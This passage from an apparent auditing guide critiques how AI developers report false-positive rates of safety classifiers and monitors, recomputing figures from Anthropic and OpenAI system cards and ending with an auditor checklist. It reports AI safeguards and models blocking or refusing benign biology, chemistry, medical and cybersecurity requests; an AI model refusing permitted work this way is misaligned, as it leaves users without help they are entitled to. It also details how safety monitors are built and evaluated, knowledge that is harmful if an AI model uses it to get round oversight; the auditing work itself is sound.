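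Cunningham and colleagues measured a baseline closer to a fair one by building a version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers and a CBRN policy. It refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate of 0.05% is 32% lower than that, and 97% lower than the 1.74% that *Constitutional Classifiers* gives for CBRN subjects.

| Older figure used as the baseline | Apparent reduction |
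|---|---|
| 1.74% (improved 2025 method, CBRN policy) | 97% |
| 0.38% (2025 method, chemical weapons only) | 87% |
| 0.073% (older design rebuilt, CBRN policy) | 32% |

The 32% figure is the most defensible of the three, but it is still rough. The rebuilt system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5, so their users may have differed. If each rate came from at least about 90,000 independent queries, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates.

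Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.073% probably has little to do with better classifiers. The 2025 system's thresholds had to satisfy fairly loose limits on WildChat, whereas Anthropic set the rebuilt system to refuse only 0.1% of it. Two of the intermediate systems in the 2026 paper refused 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic, less than the final system did. The final system used less compute than those two and allowed fewer successful attacks, but its false-alarm rate was roughly the same or slightly worse.

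Anthropic has also used the 0.38 figure inconsistently. In 2025 it reported the figure as an increase too small to be statistically significant. In 2026 it used the figure as the baseline for an 87% drop, and Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the figure had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. If the increase might have been zero, there might have been nothing to reduce. Even on the favourable assumption that the 19 conversations are a simple count, and ignoring every other difference, the 87% has a range of about 78% to 92%.

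### Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions

Anthropic gives the figure twice in its launch announcement for Fable 5. It says that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and, citing early data, that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback.

The announcement doesn't give a figure of 0.05%. Anyone who quotes "0.05% of queries" for Fable 5 has probably taken it from Cunningham and colleagues, who measured different classifiers on a different model six months earlier. That rate and the one in the announcement could be compatible if sessions were long, but they can't be converted into each other without the average session length.

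The main doubt about this claim is whether sessions from before the general release resembled those of the general public. Sampling error is the smallest concern. If Anthropic had observed fallbacks in 4.5% of sessions, about 4,700 independent sessions would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate was under 5%, and a product of this size would have that many very quickly.

The larger gap is that Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of those fallbacks that were mistakes. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards will "sometimes catch harmless requests" but didn't estimate how often. The share also depends on what counts as a mistake, because at launch Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Suppose fallbacks occurred in 4% of sessions, three quarters of them were harmless biology questions covered by that policy, and the rest were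 errors. The session FPR would be about 1% under the policy and about 4% by the standard most users would apply. The figure of under 5% is useful as a limit on how many sessions the classifiers disturbed, but it doesn't measure how accurate they were or, as the MMLU probe showed, how often they blocked questions in biology, chemistry and medicine.

The session figure may also leave out the hidden limits on frontier AI development, which produced no visible fallback. Anthropic forecast that these limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, which can't be added to a share of sessions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for getting the balance wrong and said it would make the limits visible. It also reports that a spokesperson warned of more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The forecast for the hidden limits would not have applied to the visible ones.

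The June figure also doesn't describe the product people use now. Anthropic has since announced percentage reductions, but these don't give a current rate because it didn't publish the rates they started from. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, says that "many queries" on biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models, but it gives no rate and refers readers to the system card for safety results.

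The product page allows one indirect check. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap suggests that the safeguards made the model fail few of these tasks. It doesn't put an upper bound on the number of false alarms, because a task can still succeed after a fallback to the weaker model, and a test of this kind contains few of the questions that patients, students or security staff ask.

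### What system cards measure

Developers publish a system card, a long document of safety tests, with most major models. An auditor who searches one for a false-positive rate will usually find several numbers that look similar.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a standard safety test that scores the share of answers that are not unsafe. The model scored 1.000 in six of eight categories, but a model that refused every request would also score 1.000, so the test doesn't measure false positives. The card's social bias test counts wrongful refusals as wrong answers, and OpenAI found that they accounted for many of the agent's errors on questions that gave enough information to answer.

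The card also reports on two automated checks for biological danger. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether that content is dangerous enough to block.

| | Recall | Precision | Test material | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | Meant to represent production traffic | Synthetic |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately difficult examples | Biology experts |

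Recall is the share of the target items that a check catches. Neither recall nor precision is an FPR, but together with prevalence they determine it. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms, and the number of correct flags is recall times the number of target items. Dividing the false alarms by the benign items gives

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × prevalence / (1 − prevalence).

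For the reasoning monitor, the product of the first two factors is 0.457. If half of the test examples were dangerous, the FPR on that set was 46%. If a quarter were, it was 15%, and if a tenth were, it was 5%. The card doesn't give the proportion with these results. For the topic classifier, the same calculation gives an FPR of 0.35% if 1% of the material was about biology and 1.8% if 5% was. The topic classifier's false alarms only send harmless content to the second check, so users would notice them much less.

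Readers can work out a minimum sample size from rounded figures. The smallest counts that give a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 are 105 dangerous examples and 136 flags, 88 of them correct. If OpenAI counted each example once, the monitor raised at least 48 false alarms in the test. At that minimum size, the 95% interval for the precision would run from about 56% to 73%. The card gives no set sizes or intervals next to the table.

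These results can't be applied to ordinary use. OpenAI built the monitor's test set from attacks that an earlier version had missed and from borderline dual-use cases, so its FPR there is probably much higher than on routine biology questions. Its precision may still be lower in production, where dangerous requests are far rarer. OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95. If it measured recall on the same examples, the 0.960 is partly a result of that choice. The best feature of the monitor's test is that, according to OpenAI, biology experts labelled every example by hand and checked their standards against each other.

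Anthropic's system cards discuss "over-refusal", which is when the model itself declines a benign prompt. In the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The Opus 5 card places that model's rate among the lowest of any recent model. According to the Sonnet 5 card, however, that model refused more benign requests than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests for Claude Code.

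Statements like these can all be true even when users are often blocked, because they describe only the model's own answers in the areas tested. They leave out the classifiers, which caused about three quarters of the refusals in Jordan's test of Opus 5. To judge whether a rate is "very low", an auditor would also need the number of benign prompts and the number refused.

### A checklist for auditors

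1. Get the counts. Ask for the number of flags and the number of items, then recalculate the exact upper bound. If items come from the same users, ask for the number of users as well.
2. Name the unit. Don't compare queries with conversations or sessions unless the developer has measured both on the same traffic.
3. Find out what the denominator contains. Ask about the product, dates, excluded customers, and exchanges that another safeguard had already stopped.
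4. Decide whether the figure is a flag rate or an FPR. On ordinary traffic, accept a complete flag rate as an approximate upper limit. On a test set with many harmful items, reject it as a substitute.
5. Check the labels. Ask who judged the items benign, under which version of the policy, and whether they knew the classifier's decision. Get the number of undecidable items.
6. List the components. The figure should say whether it includes the model's own refusals, rerouted answers and classifiers for other subjects.
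7. Ask whether anyone used the same data to train the classifier, choose a version or set the threshold, and how many tests came before the published one.
8. For an increase or a reduction, ask for the paired counts on identical items. If the policy, unit or threshold changed too, don't credit the whole difference to the classifier.
9. Treat "not significant" as a missing result until the developer supplies an interval.
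10. Look for the rate in the groups most likely to be blocked, and for the size of those groups.
11. Match the version. If the classifier or its policy has changed since the test, the figure is history, and the developer should run the new version on a fresh sample.
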